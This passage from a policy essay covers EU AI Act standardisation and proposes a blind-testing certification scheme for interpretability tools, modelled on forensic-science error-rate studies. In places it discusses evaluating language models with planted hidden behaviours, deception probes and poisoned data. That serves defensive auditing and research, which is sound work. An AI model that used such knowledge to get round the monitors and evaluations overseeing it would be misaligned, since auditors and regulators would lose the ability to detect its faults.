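6. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

*EU's AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reports that the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the UK and Switzerland. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Leon Smith) lists the related subjects in the request, which include transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Explainability is not a separate item, so any test of it would have to fit under one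 of the others.

The drafts are late, and CEN and CENELEC now let JTC 21 publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. This saves time but removes one chance to add something the enquiry draft left out, such as a test of explanations.

The Commission must monitor the drafting and verify, in step 5, that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reminded the Commission of these duties in a letter. Because the Act contains no explicit faithfulness requirement, a standard could pass the Commission's check without requiring faithfulness.

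Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The standard's text may still matter a great deal for the bank, because the provider of a credit model normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, and the standard may contain the only detailed requirements that anyone applies. If it requires "information that helps users interpret the output", the provider will check that the information is there, but probably not whether it is true.

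JTC 21's first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, took more than three years from the Commission's request. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers that follow EN 18286 are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The presumption doesn't extend to Articles 13 or 14, so following the standard is no evidence that a tool's explanations are right. Holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no evidence of that either.

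### Common specifications as a fallback

If the standards bodies don't deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself, as common specifications. It can do so when it has asked for a standard and one of the following is true:

- no standards body accepts the request
- the standard doesn't arrive by the deadline
- the standard doesn't comply with the request
- the standard doesn't deal adequately with fundamental rights

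To adopt common specifications, the Commission must also have cited no harmonised standard for the same requirements and not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard, it repeals any overlapping specifications.

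The Commission could in principle use this power to require interpretability tools to find postcode in a set of test models. It could justify this on fundamental rights grounds, since a tool that misses hidden discrimination leaves applicants unprotected. But it would struggle to argue that no standard is coming while JTC 21 is making progress on transparency. It would also face the same technical problem as JTC 21, which is that nobody has established which test of faithfulness should count.

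### The drafts that touch on explanation

Many descriptions of prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard that once seemed most relevant, are out of date. An older catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the draft's subjects as logging, transparency and human oversight. According to a later ISS entry, a separate project took over transparency and human oversight in March 2026. JTC 21 has since split those two topics from each other.

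| Draft | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from 28 May to 27 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft in November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Draft |

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers which events a system should record and how to store and protect the records. Its purposes include analysing hazards, detecting substantial modifications and helping deployers monitor the system. None of its headings is about explanations.

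Logs could still help someone test an explanation. If the bank recorded the exact inputs its model received for each refused applicant, the auditor could rerun the applications with other postcodes. The draft has a clause headed "Input data", but it falls under the special rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A log of only when the bank's model ran and what it decided would not be enough to repeat the decision, so the auditor should ask the bank to keep the inputs and the model version too.

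The human oversight draft is the most relevant to interpretability tools. Germany's standards body, DIN, published a version of it for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", is about a page long and has two parts, one on supporting the people assigned to oversee the system and one on their training material. Neither part's heading mentions checking that a tool's explanations are faithful.

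The clause before it includes a part headed "Testing for automation bias", which is people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Such a test could include the bank's interpretability tool. Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations, 20 of which the tester has made wrong. The officers accept eight of the wrong ones without explanations and 12 with the tool's explanations. The tool has made them easier to mislead, which the bank should know before using it. A good result would be harder to interpret, because officers who reject all 20 wrong recommendations may be relying on their own experience, or the tool may be helping them without being faithful.

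Part 2, on transparency, is the natural place for a test of explanations. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a catalogue of technology standards, gives Part 2's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. The scope doesn't mention faithfulness. Part 4 has the same kind of scope for the accuracy of AI systems, so a test there would probably measure how well the bank predicts defaults.

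No heading or scope statement in the four parts names a test for faithfulness. A clause could still contain such a requirement, or JTC 21 could add one before publication, but the requirement would need to be specific to be useful. Seth and Sankarapu sort existing measures of explanation quality into six groups, including faithfulness and complexity, the second of which rewards simple explanations. If a standard required a vendor only to "measure the quality of explanations", a tool that gave every refused applicant the same short reason could score very well on complexity. Even if the standard required a faithfulness score, the vendor could still choose settings that favour its tool. Seth and Sankarapu recommend separate benchmarks for sectors such as finance, which a horizontal standard covering every sector is unlikely to provide.

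### Other European documents

European bodies can also adopt international standards. CEN and CENELEC's members finished a formal vote on adopting ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, in August 2025, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). Adoption would make it a European standard, but it would carry a presumption of conformity only if the Commission separately decided to cite it. The taxonomy lists things for the bank to disclose but provides no way to test them. Adopting ISO/IEC TS 6254 would have a similarly limited effect because it mainly describes methods.

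Germany's DIN SPEC 92001-3, published in 2023, is a guide to explainability over an AI system's life cycle. It describes why modern systems are opaque and how explanations might help different people at different stages. A DIN SPEC doesn't need the broad agreement that a full German standard does, so a small group can publish one quickly. This guide may help the bank plan which explanations to produce, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

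The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, approaches the subject through security. In 2023, its Securing Artificial Intelligence group published a report on the "explicability and transparency" of AI processing, which concentrates on what designers should document and record so that someone can later account for a system's behaviour. ETSI has since published a full European Standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which addresses threats such as poisoned training data. The standard contains 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). Security matters to an auditor because someone who can tamper with a model could also cause the tool that explains it to give false explanations, but securing the tool does not guarantee that its explanations are correct.

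### The 2026 Omnibus and its deadlines

The delay in producing standards has changed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. Their amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026.

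| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the postponement was that the full set of standards was not expected until late 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies that enforce the rules. Fixed dates give providers more certainty, but they also mean the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. If the transparency standard isn't in the Official Journal by December 2027, the bank will have to meet Article 13 without a presumption of conformity.

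The bank's current model might avoid these duties for much longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system already in service before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore avoid the duties by introducing a model in November 2027 and leaving its design alone. Lenders often retrain credit models as the economy changes, so they may lose this exemption if regulators count retraining as a significant change. The GDPR right to an explanation doesn't depend on these dates.

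### Who writes the standards

A provider that wanted to avoid a demanding faithfulness test could argue against it in JTC 21, and outsiders would struggle to find out. According to a complaint described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the drafts and don't publish minutes of their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made the complaint because it wanted public access to minutes and working documents, and a better balance between industry and other interests.

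The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025, received a detailed reply from the Commission in February 2026, and wrote again in April. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the bodies' work on AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding, so their effect will depend on what the Commission does.

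Openness would be particularly valuable for interpretability because a small technical choice can determine which tools pass. If a standard specified changes to the inputs that favoured one vendor's attribution method, the minutes might show who proposed them and whether anyone objected. Some confidentiality is legitimate because experts may speak more freely in private and companies may share commercial information. But the committee could publish its reasons for choosing a test without attributing every remark. The price of drafts is a smaller barrier. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20, which a bank can easily afford but which might discourage a student or a small charity from commenting.

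### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The bank may build its loan-screening system on a language model from another company. The AI Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 Code of Practice offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

The Code's chapter on safety and security asks providers of these models to run scientifically rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations. Suggested methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and "model organisms", which are models with planted problems like those in AuditBench. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its internal activity where appropriate, so they could use probes or SAEs. The Code also mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging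 safety measure.

These provisions treat interpretability as one way to evaluate models, but they don't require it or set a minimum faithfulness score. A provider could meet the Code's requirement for rigour with behavioural tests alone, and based on AuditBench's results, those tests might find more than white-box tools would. If the provider relies on an interpretability result, the same requirement gives a regulator grounds to ask how the provider validated the tool.

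The Code is more specific about who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the Code's commitments requires providers to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone at the company should therefore be able to question a claim that a probe found no deception, though the Code doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

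The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can also evaluate models itself. Under Article 92 it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. With enough access, it could plant a known behaviour in a copy of the model and check whether the provider's interpretability tool finds it. This would test the tool on the model the provider wants to make claims about. The bank would learn less about its own loan-screening system from this test, because further training, new instructions and applicants' files could change how the model reaches a decision.

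## What would make an interpretability tool certifiable for audits?

No law or standard yet gives the bank's auditor a test that an interpretability tool could fail, so someone would have to design one. It couldn't cover "interpretability" in general. The tools in AuditBench helped with some ways of planting a behaviour and not others, and a deception probe can be nearly perfect on one kind of lie and worse than chance on another. A certificate would have to name the claim that the tool supports, the models it works on and the access it needs. For the bank, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

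| Part of the certificate | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool detects when location, directly or through other inputs, moves an applicant's predicted default risk by at least half a percentage point |
| Models | Neural networks trained on tables of loan data, up to a stated size |
| Access | The model's weights and internal activity, and 10,000 past applications |
| Missed cases | At most 5%, with 95% confidence |
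| False alarms | At most 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | After two years, or when the vendor changes the tool |

The claim needs a minimum effect, such as the half a percentage point here, because no tool could detect every influence, however small. This also limits what the bank can say. "The model does not use postcode" is a claim of absence, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent. With a certified tool, the bank could make the weaker claim that a tool which misses at most 5% of models with this fault found nothing in this one.

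The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) also favours narrow claims. It proposes that outside evaluators of AI models add reproducible evidence about internal mechanisms to their reports and tie each piece to a particular claim. A pilot of two to three years would test whether this evidence is useful.

### Lessons from forensic science

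Courts accepted many forensic methods before anyone had properly measured how often they were wrong. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), examined methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bullet markings and bitemarks. It describes a 2002 study in which the FBI used DNA tests to recheck its own microscopic hair comparisons and found that 11% of the hairs judged to match came from different people.

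A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. As PCAST points out, he was assuming that every mistake had been discovered. An interpretability vendor would make the same assumption if it cited a lack of client complaints as evidence of accuracy.

PCAST distinguishes a method's foundational validity from its validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate enough for its intended use. It is valid as applied if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. A certificate for an interpretability tool could establish only foundational validity, so the auditor would still have to show that the tool worked on the bank's model.

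PCAST's six criteria for studies of foundational validity translate fairly directly:

| Criterion for a forensic study | Equivalent for an interpretability tool |
|---|---|
| Many examiners, and many representative samples with known answers | Several audit teams, and test models like those that auditors will meet |
| Nobody in contact with the examiners knows the answers | Neither the auditors nor the vendor know which models have a planted fault |
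| Researchers fix the design and analysis in advance | The laboratory fixes the settings, metric and pass mark before the test |
| People with no stake in the result run or oversee the study | The vendor may pay for the test but doesn't run it |
| Other scientists can examine the data, software and results | The laboratory publishes the test models once it has retired them |
| Separate groups reach similar conclusions | At least two laboratories get similar error rates |

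PCAST found that firearms analysis fell short of these strict criteria. One study had measured a false positive rate of about 1 in 66, but no other study had a suitable design. Many results for interpretability tools would fail for the same reason, since they come from a single group that often includes the tool's developers.

The criteria also affect what the laboratory tests. Researchers can validate a method made up of precisely defined steps one step at a time, but if the method relies on judgement, they have to measure how often examiners reach the right answer, as PCAST emphasised in an addendum. Most interpretability tools rely on judgement, because someone has to decide what a feature labelled "Eastfield" means for applicants. AuditBench's agent sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the planted behaviour. The laboratory should therefore test the tool together with the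 people or AI agents who will use it.

The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria and hadn't said how many studies were enough. The second complaint is reasonable, and a certification scheme could avoid it by setting the number of test models and laboratories at the start.

### Planted faults and clean models

A laboratory testing the bank's tool would need credit models that rely on location and others that don't. The first group should include models that use location in different ways, for example directly through postcode or by inferring it from the nearest branch or the shops on a bank statement. The size of the effect should also vary, with many cases near the half-point threshold, because a tool that finds only large effects doesn't support the certificate's claim.

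The clean models show how often the tool raises a false alarm. They need as much extra training as the faulty ones, but on something harmless. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves traces in a model's activity. If only the faulty models had extra training, a tool could pass by detecting those traces instead of the fault. The laboratory could train half the models to penalise Eastfield addresses and the other half to penalise missed payments a little more heavily. It should also include clean models in which location correlates strongly with a factor the model legitimately uses, since those are the most likely to cause false alarms.

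The rules also have to cover tools that can return "unclear". In an example from PCAST, a method gives 990 inconclusive results and ten false positives in 1,000 tests. Its false positive rate is 1% of all tests, but 100% of the conclusive ones. PCAST recommends reporting the rate among conclusive results. If a tool returns "unclear" for a model that has a fault, the laboratory should count a miss, because the tool has not detected the fault. Otherwise, a vendor could improve its tool's record by making it return "unclear" for difficult models.

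### How many test models are enough

A tool that finds the fault in every test model may still miss some in practice. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, then

Chance of no misses in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. To bring the bound down to a chosen p, the laboratory needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

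n is 59 for a bound of 5% and 299 for a bound of 1%. PCAST uses the same calculation to warn against claims of a zero error rate. A study with no errors in 100 independent tests is compatible with a true error rate as high as 3%, and one with no errors in ten tests is compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

Requiring a perfect score on 59 models would also reject many good tools. One with a true miss rate of only 1% would have a 55% chance of passing (0.99⁵⁹). A larger test that allows a few misses gives the same assurance and is fairer to good tools:

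| Misses allowed | Faulty models needed for a 5% bound | Chance that a tool with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The same numbers apply to false alarms, so a scheme that allowed up to four errors of each kind would need 181 faulty models and 181 clean ones.

These calculations assume that each case is independent, which is rarely true of existing benchmarks. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours, each planted in four ways. If a tool can detect flattery in one model, it will probably detect it in the others. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this:

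Effective number of cases = number of models / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models per behaviour, and ρ is the correlation between results for models that share a behaviour. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a tool found the behaviour in all 56 models:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
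| 0 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.5 | About 22 | 13% |
| 1 | 14 | 19% |

The laboratory cannot estimate ρ for a tool with a perfect record, because the tool's results don't vary. The cautious approach is to count behaviours instead of models, which gives a bound of 19%.

Finding 59 distinct faults in a large language model would be hard, and finding 299 would be much harder. A narrower claim, such as one about how small credit models use location, would be easier to test. These models take little compute to train, so a laboratory could make hundreds that use location in different ways and to different degrees. The models would still be partly related if one team built them all from the same loan data, which is a good reason to get test models from several teams.

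### How often an alarm is right

Even a tool with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 has the flaw, and the tool detects 90% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models:

- 100 have the flaw, and the tool flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are clean, and the tool flags 495 of them

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. PCAST gives a formula for the same quantity:

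Chance that an alarm is right = B / (B + odds against the flaw)

B is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds against the flaw are 99 to 1, so the answer is 18 / (18 + 99), or 15%. The result depends heavily on how common the flaw is:

| Models with the flaw | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a cleared model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
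| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

Nobody knows what share of lenders' models rely on location, so a certificate should give the tool's false positive and false negative rates and let the auditor calculate how likely an alarm is to be correct under several assumed shares. PCAST thought that a forensic method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower. At 5%, an alarm about a rare flaw would justify further investigation but would be poor grounds for a penalty.

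Showing that false alarms are rare enough to solve this problem would take a lot of testing. If 1% of models had the flaw and the tool still detected 90% of those flawed models, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be right. Establishing that rate would require testing 2,995 independent clean models without a single false alarm.

A second test is usually more practical. If it had the same error rates as the first tool and its mistakes were independent, about 77% of the models that both flagged would have the flaw. The auditor could use a direct test, such as changing the postcode along with everything else that reveals the address and rescoring the application. A second tool that reads the same internal activity would be a worse choice because it could easily make the same mistakes as the first.

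### Simple baselines and independent laboratories

A tool can meet both limits and still not be worth buying. If it finds 178 of 181 faults and an auditor with a spreadsheet of altered applications finds 177, the tool has added almost nothing. Agents in AuditBench often did better with black-box methods than with tools that read the model's internal activity. The laboratory should therefore give a comparison group the same models, time and budget but not the tool, and report the difference on the certificate. A tool that does no better might still be useful when altered applications are unavailable, but the vendor should have to say so.

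Two laboratories should then repeat the test. PCAST found only two well-designed studies of fingerprint analysis. One suggested that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306, and the other suggested it could be as high as 1 in 18. Anyone who had seen only the first study would have had far too much confidence in the method.

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It requires them to be impartial, validate the methods they develop, evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements and monitor their performance, including by comparing results with other laboratories where possible. An accreditation body checks a laboratory against the standard and accredits it for a stated list of tests, so accreditation to test steel would not cover testing interpretability tools.

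Accreditation would give the auditor some assurance that the laboratory ran the location test properly, but not that the test itself works. PCAST insists that accreditation, certification, standard protocols and professional experience cannot replace measured error rates, and notes that pseudoscientific disciplines have such practices too. An interpretability scheme that began by accrediting laboratories, before anyone had built the reference models, would repeat a mistake forensic science has already made.

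The laboratories would also have to agree on settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a flip rate of about 73% in evidence about circuits when researchers made different but defensible analytic choices. Fixing the metric lowered this rate more than fixing any other choice, but only by about 14 percentage points. A scheme that standardised the metric and let the vendor make the other choices would therefore leave most of this variation.

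One remedy is to fix every setting in advance and publish the plan with a timestamp, as *Explanation Multiplicity* did before its main experiments. Another is to run the tool under several reasonable settings and report the range. The laboratory should do both, because a fixed plan prevents the vendor from choosing a favourable result but doesn't reveal how fragile that result is. The paper also reports a basic problem with existing tools, which is that one of seven documented methods in a public circuit-finding library did not run on the library's own standard task.

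### Retesting and controls

A certificate covers a particular version of a tool, tested on particular kinds of model. If the vendor retrains its SAE or changes the language model that labels the features, the old error rates may no longer hold. The scheme could allow minor changes after a short test on fresh cases, but require a full test for any change that affects the tool's conclusions. When the bank retrains its credit model, the tool wouldn't need a new certificate if the new model still belonged to the certified class, but the auditor would need to check that the tool works on it.

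Forensic laboratories use controls for a similar purpose. The FBI's standards for DNA testing require examiners to run them alongside the evidence, to check for contamination and confirm that the process worked, as PCAST describes. The auditor could do the following:

1. Make two copies of the bank's model.
2. Train one to rely on location just above the certified threshold, and give the other the same amount of harmless training.
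3. Have someone else mix the copies with the original and remove the labels.
4. Run the tool on all three models.
5. Stop if it misses the planted fault or reports a fault in one copy that neither the original model nor its training can explain.

Finding one planted copy is weak statistical evidence that the tool works, since it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. A miss is much more informative, because it gives the auditor good reason not to rely on the tool for this model, even if the tool is certified.

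### Four proposals for auditing

Recent proposals for making interpretability useful to auditors address different parts of this problem. Lee and colleagues focus on the claims, which they say must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a bank to use a feature as evidence, the feature would have to be a stable part of the model, and changing it would need to have predictable effects. The bank would also have to say beforehand what result would disprove its claim about the feature.

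Lee and colleagues judge that many current explanations don't meet their conditions for falsifiability. Altering a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, and several features can each appear to cause one behaviour. The conditions would make a sensible entry requirement for certification, because a laboratory can't test a claim that no result would contradict. Meeting them wouldn't be enough, though, because a falsifiable claim can still be false.

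*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets eight requirements that divide the work between people with different expertise. In the bank's case, lending specialists would define what the model must not do, and technical auditors would find and validate the relevant circuits. The explanation would have to be put in lending terms, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour it covers. If the bank then corrected the model, someone would check that the correction lasted and had no side effects.

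The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the requirements. They can't automatically find circuits at scale, and they can't translate them faithfully into a specialist's concepts with measured coverage. If a certificate required both, no current tool would qualify. The bank's certificate requires less, because a tool can reliably detect dependence on location without explaining the whole mechanism. The auditor would know that something was wrong but might not know how to fix it.

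Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers continuously review published work, adding replications, failed attempts and criticisms too small to publish as papers. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines for professional auditors. Their example is a hypothetical medical model that labels a patient's symptoms as urgent or not. A study uses patching to find the components responsible for the label. Its data and baselines are sound, and auditors can reproduce its plots, but it measures success only by the probability of "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the raw outputs for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components no longer matter.

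For example, suppose a model has three possible labels, "urgent", "not urgent" and "unclear", each with a raw output of 2 and so a probability of 33%. If patching a component lowers the output for "unclear" to 0, the probabilities of "urgent" and "not urgent" both rise to 47%. The component seems to support the "urgent" label even though it doesn't help the model choose between "urgent" and "not urgent".

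Lan and colleagues also suggest software that would trace each claim to its evidence and grade it. For example, they outline grades from A to E for the claim that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Such grades could help an auditor decide which studies to read first, but by themselves they wouldn't show how often claims with each grade are wrong. To find out, someone would have to grade claims about models with known mechanisms and count how many of those graded A were true. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set minimum requirements, and say nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

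In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) suggest that private auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers might demand the evidence, as well as regulators. They want developers to build models that are easier to inspect, with permanent logs that link each decision to the circuits behind it, and they want certifiers to repeat standard tests whenever a model changes. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model gives false confidence. Their proposed logs carry this risk too, because an entry that attributes a refusal to the "missed payments" circuit is only as reliable as the method used to name that circuit.

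Private demand could still get a scheme started sooner than regulation would. The bank could refuse to buy a tool that had no blind test results, and its insurer could charge more if the tool missed too many faults. Both would need the error rates that a certificate would report.

### What existing benchmarks supply

Researchers have built versions of several parts of the scheme, though for different purposes and on different models:

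| Part of the scheme | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanisms | InterpBench's 86 small networks | Realistic models with backup routes to a decision |
| Planted faults | AuditBench's 56 language models | Many more than 14 independent behaviours |
| Clean models | Cywiński and colleagues' comparison with models that had no secret | Enough harmlessly trained models to measure false alarms |
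| Sealed cases | MIB's private test set | Sealed cases for complete audits |
| Simple baselines | AuditBench's chat-only agent and CircuitKIT's random circuits | An agreed margin that a tool has to beat |
| Independent repeats | Second Look Research, a project to replicate interpretability and safety studies | Accredited laboratories that follow one protocol |
| Stated uncertainty | NIST's statistical methods for AI benchmarks | Regular use of such methods for interpretability tools |
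| Retesting | Version control for reference models, which Lan and colleagues recommend | Agreed rules on which changes cancel a certificate |

The lack of clean models may be the easiest gap to fill. AuditBench already has the training methods and the agent, so it could add models trained on harmless subjects.

Independent laboratories would be harder to arrange because someone has to pay for them and keep the test cases secret. PCAST recommended that NIST continually evaluate forensic methods. NIST could do the same for interpretability tools with a budget and a mandate, and its AI testing programme already uses data that developers haven't seen.

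Even with all these parts in place, someone would still have to choose the pass marks, and the right ones depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. A bank looking for faults in its own model might accept many false alarms so that it misses very few faults, but a regulator deciding on a fine should not accept that many false alarms.

### Tools built to pass the test

Once a certificate has commercial value, vendors will design their tools to get one. Seth and Sankarapu describe three ways to manipulate existing measures of explanations. A vendor can adjust the test's settings until its tool scores well, optimise explanations for the metric without making them more faithful, or choose inputs that make an explanation look robust when it isn't. If the benchmark is fixed and public, a vendor could also tune its tool to the test's particular faults.

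Sealed cases and fixed settings would prevent the simplest of these, but not repeated attempts. A tool that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of missing none in 59 new cases. If the vendor submits ten versions with the same miss rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The scheme should limit the number of attempts and publish every result, including failures. The laboratory could also compare the tool's scores on public and sealed cases, since a large gap would suggest the vendor had tuned the tool to the public cases. Lan and colleagues recommend checking whether test material has leaked into a method's training or design, and repeating suspicious results on more strictly protected cases.

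Designing a tool to pass the test can be fine, because if the test closely resembles a real audit, a tool that passes will probably work in one. The harder problem is that planted faults may differ from those that arise in ordinary training, and keeping the planted faults secret doesn't fix this. Even a vendor who isn't trying to game the test could build a tool that finds every planted fault but misses the real ones.

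Real cases could provide a partial check. When a lender discovers through complaints or direct testing that its model relied on location, a laboratory could run certified tools on the old version without telling the operators about the fault. These cases would be few, and biased towards faults that people can find without interpretability tools. But if a certified tool regularly missed such faults, the scheme would have good reason to suspend the tool's certificate. PCAST similarly suggested hiding proficiency tests in examiners' ordinary casework, because people who know they are being tested may make fewer mistakes than usual.

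### Standardising too early

Researchers still disagree about what faithfulness means, so a standard written now might lead vendors to keep using weak methods just because those methods are certified. Lan and colleagues reply that work on standards should start early because it would reveal disagreements and practical needs while the field is still small enough to organise. They answer the objection that methods change too quickly by arguing that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last, much as good programming practice has outlasted particular software tools.

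The first reply is stronger than the second. Activation patching may well last, but many of its details are still disputed, including which replacement activity to use. The scheme described here avoids part of the problem by standardising the test instead of the tool. The test could be applied to any method, including those not yet invented, and weak methods would fail. The test itself could still become outdated, particularly if its planted faults no longer resembled those in current models, so it would need an expiry date too.

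The history of DNA analysis suggests that demanding standards can improve a young method. When DNA evidence first reached US courts in the late 1980s, people called it infallible, although laboratories had no validated rules for deciding when two samples matched. After a New York court ruled DNA evidence inadmissible in a 1989 case, scientists worked together on reliable procedures, and PCAST now describes the analysis of samples from one person as the "gold standard" of forensic science. PCAST was more cautious about samples that mix DNA from several people. It accepted some software for mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA, and asked for more evidence before the software was used outside those limits. An interpretability certificate could begin with narrow limits too, and widen them as laboratories tested more kinds of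 model.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published expectations for machine learning that are not yet binding. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* presents initial objectives for AI that assists people. The guidance gives companies early notice of what EASA may expect and a baseline that can be refined for more autonomous systems. EASA counts explainability and assurance of the learning process among its foundation concepts. The second version, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also includes a section on making the objectives proportionate.

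An interpretability scheme could also start with draft objectives and set stricter ones for uses where mistakes do more harm. But it would lack a regulator like aviation's, which can refuse to approve an aircraft. Until someone has similar authority over interpretability tools, companies could ignore draft objectives with few consequences.

Laboratories could begin by publishing test results without setting a pass mark. They might report that a tool missed five of 59 independent faults, so its true miss rate could be as high as 17%, and that it raised two false alarms on 59 clean models. The bank's auditor could use those figures to decide how much weight to give the tool's output, and a later standards committee could use them as some evidence of what limits are achievable.
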